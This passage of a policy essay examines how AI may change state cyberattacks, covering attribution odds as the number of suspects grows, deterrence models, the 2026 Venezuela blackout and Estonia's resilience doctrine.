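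Secret knowledge of software flaws matters less than many people think, because vendors are slow to fix publicly known ones. Vendors of industrial control systems took 150 days on average, according to Smeets. Attackers find it harder to learn what a tool will encounter inside a particular network and how to handle it. For Stuxnet, the United States and Israel relied on a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic to gather intelligence on Iran's centrifuges.

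### What AI makes cheaper

Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers, not of vulnerable targets, has limited the number of attacks. In one British government survey it cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. AI can replace some of the missing skilled labour.

AI does much less for the other things on Smeets's list. The table gives a rough judgement.

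| What the attacker needs | How much AI helps |
|---|---|
| Writing attack code and exploiting known flaws | A lot |
| Exploring a network and sorting stolen data | A lot |
| Intelligence on a particular plant | Some, but an AI agent cannot pose as a mechanic |
| Testing | Some, but unusual equipment still has to be bought or copied |
| Coordination with the armed forces and other agencies | Little |
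| Legal and political authority | Almost none |

Legal limits can hold back even a rich and technically advanced country, and a better AI model would not remove them. The Dutch military's cyber command, for example, has lacked a mandate for reconnaissance, which makes it hard to find targets and prepare operations before a war.

Some governments can skip much of this work. Leaders who care little about norms or laws are more likely to choose cruder operations, according to an American University review of Smeets's book. States under tighter constraints need detailed knowledge of the target, custom tools and efforts to avoid hitting bystanders. AI therefore helps the least careful governments most, because skilled labour makes up a larger share of what they need. A newcomer is closer to being able to wipe computers indiscriminately across a rival country than to being able to switch off a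 single radar station.

States can also buy hacking capabilities they cannot build. Many governments without strong hackers of their own have bought phone spyware such as Pegasus, which is made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Others hire hackers, whom the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars* describes as increasingly central to states' economic espionage. Buying or hiring is quicker than training a unit, but a seller can refuse a customer, and a hired group may work for several clients or talk if the police catch it. Most of this market serves spying rather than sabotage.

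AI is therefore likely to increase the number of states that can attack much more than the number that resemble North Korea. Few countries depend so little on networks, trade so little, are already under so many sanctions and also have nuclear weapons. A typical small state has banks, phone networks and trading partners, so a stronger enemy could punish it in many ways. AI may increase what such a state gains from attacking without reducing C. The governments most likely to join North Korea's category are those that are already isolated or, like Iran's in 2026, already at war.

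### More suspects

A simple calculation shows how much harder attribution becomes as the number of capable attackers grows. Suppose investigators find evidence that is ten times likelier if one particular state was responsible than if any other suspect was. They also start with equal suspicion of every state capable of the attack. With N suspects, their confidence in the culprit is

10 / (10 + N − 1)

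The probability that the evidence points to the right state is 10/13, or 77%, with four suspects and 10/29, or 34%, with 20. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but with 20 suspects the state it points to is probably innocent. To reach 77% with 20 suspects, investigators would need evidence about 63 times likelier if that state were responsible than if another suspect were.

In practice, governments do not suspect everyone equally. After a huge cryptocurrency theft, North Korea is the obvious suspect, and few governments would have a reason to hack a Polish heating plant. Motive narrows the list less when the attacker makes no demand or sells its services. AI may also weaken the evidence. Murphy and Stone point out that investigators have relied heavily on human traces, such as a group's habits in designing attacks and its reuse of malware. Two governments using the same AI agents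 may leave much the same traces.

Baliga and colleagues analysed a problem created by unequal suspicion, in which a quiet state can attack more safely without improving its disguise. Suppose one of the four suspects in the earlier case is so aggressive that investigators start out ten times as suspicious of it as of each of the others. If a quiet state attacks and leaves the same evidence as before, confidence in its guilt is only 10/(10 + 10 + 1 + 1), or 45%, down from 77%.

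When the quiet states respond by attacking more, the first aggressor comes under less suspicion and can then attack more as well. This escalation has a limit because the model has a single equilibrium.

States have exploited such reputations. Baliga and colleagues cite the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, where, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony using North Korean internet addresses. Mistakes can also happen without deception. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into American military networks. The Pentagon initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi because the attacks seemed to come from there.

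In the model, a government that can commit to a policy in advance should get tougher with the adversaries it can most easily deter, not with the most aggressive ones. These are states whose attacks are easy to attribute, or that respond strongly to the threat of punishment, for instance because their own networks are vulnerable. After an ambiguous attack, the government may do better to retaliate less. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky argue in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that concentrating on China and Russia tempts other countries to attack.

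On this reasoning, threats against North Korea are largely wasted, but threats might work against a connected, trading state that has just acquired AI agents. Mutual vulnerability would then matter most among such states. Politically, no American president could easily explain going easier on North Korea after it stole $6 billion. The advice also comes from a formal model that nobody has tested against a record of real decisions.

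### Venezuela in January 2026

Small states are more often targets than attackers. On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. At a press conference that day, President Trump said the city's lights had largely been turned off "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had worked together to clear a path for the aircraft.

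These statements confirm that Cyber Command took part, but neither man said outright that hackers had cut the power. Unnamed American officials later told the New York Times that a cyberattack caused the blackout and that most of the city got its electricity back within minutes. The raid also included airstrikes, which can damage power lines, so the official statements alone do not establish the cause.

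If the newspaper's account is right, the operation contrasts with Libya in 2011, when the United States dropped a similar idea against another weak opponent. By 2026 Cyber Command had more freedom to act and the military had spent months planning the raid, so authority and preparation time were smaller obstacles. The case fits the prediction that the worst attacks fall on states that cannot hit back. But Venezuela's weakness in cyberspace was only a small part of its vulnerability, since it could do little to the United States by any means and Washington was willing to send bombers and troops.

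### Could small states deter larger ones?

The United States might have hesitated if Venezuela had had better hackers. *The Promises and Perils of a Minimum Cyber Deterrence Posture* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2022) makes the general case that small and middle powers with advanced digital economies would not have to win a cyber conflict to deter a stronger enemy. Like the smaller nuclear powers, they would only have to convince that enemy that an attack would bring unacceptable damage in return.

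Some argue that small states have certain advantages. They have fewer systems to defend and fewer organisations to coordinate, while a great power has a large economy full of targets. On this view, a small state would do better to concentrate on crippling one important sector than to do modest damage to many. It could also threaten something a particular government values highly, such as its hold on power.

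However, the most sophisticated operations can cost tens of millions of euros to prepare, and the attacker may have to repeat much of the work several times a year as the target's networks change. Cheaper attacks tend to be indiscriminate, which is a problem for a democracy that wants to obey the laws of war. AI could reduce the cost of renewing access, but a small state would still need strong defences first, because acquiring the ability to carry out such attacks also makes it a more important target.

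Faesen and colleagues recommend retaliating covertly where possible to limit escalation. They acknowledge that covert retaliation deters only the state that suffers it, whereas open retaliation can also warn others.

Events since 2022 give little support to the idea that small states can deter great powers with cyberattacks. Faesen and colleagues suggested that Iran could claim a kind of minimum cyber deterrent at a fraction of what the United States spends. Four years later, the United States and Israel bombed Iran, and attacks on American water systems did not make them stop. Ukraine's volunteer hackers did not stop Russia either. A small cyber arsenal might still discourage lesser attacks, but no public example exists of one keeping a great power from going to war.

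### Estonia's alternative

Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, propose that small states should keep attacks from achieving their purpose. Their working group includes senior Estonian officials, such as the head of the national cyber security centre, but the paper presents its doctrine as the work of experts, not as a law or government decision. Two of the ten authors work for Nortal, a technology company with a public-sector business.

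The doctrine has six parts:

1. **Choose what must not fail.** The government identifies the few functions whose loss would endanger lives, finance, public order or the state itself, and rehearses a fallback for each.
2. **Protect the basis of digital trust.** It hardens the services that other systems depend on until breaking them costs more than an attacker can afford.
3. **Set a minimum standard.** Regulators can suspend unsafe services or force them into a fallback mode.
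4. **Defend at machine speed.** Defenders receive legal authority in advance to act within hours, and others review their actions afterwards.
5. **Mobilise the population.** Professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens all have a part in the defence.
6. **Tell the truth first.** The government discloses incidents quickly, so that an attacker gains less from making it look incompetent or dishonest.

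The urgency comes partly from how fast attackers now exploit new flaws. Raieste and colleagues cite figures showing that the average time between the disclosure of a widely exploited flaw and its first use fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. They do not expect to keep every attacker out, but they want attacks to become "non-decisive", meaning that an incident does not grow into a crisis.

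This is deterrence by denial, and it avoids several of the problems above. Defenders don't need to know who attacked, so the number of suspects doesn't matter. In principle, it also works against an enemy with nothing to lose. In the model, an attacker with an expected cost of 2 gives up once its gain falls below 2, so defenders would have to remove more than four-fifths of the original gain of 10. That would be difficult, but no punishment in the earlier table could have stopped this attacker.

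Raieste and colleagues assume that campaigns against democracies mainly aim to destroy public trust, which a prompt and honest government can protect. The doctrine is less suited to theft, which can succeed whether or not the public trusts its government. North Korea will keep stealing as long as it can sell what it takes, so exchanges need stronger controls on withdrawals and a way to freeze stolen money within minutes.

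Estonia's record is encouraging, with no blackouts like Ukraine's. This fits what persistence theory predicts for a weak state with energetic defenders, but NATO's protection could also explain it. A small state without allies would be a better test of whether resilience is enough.
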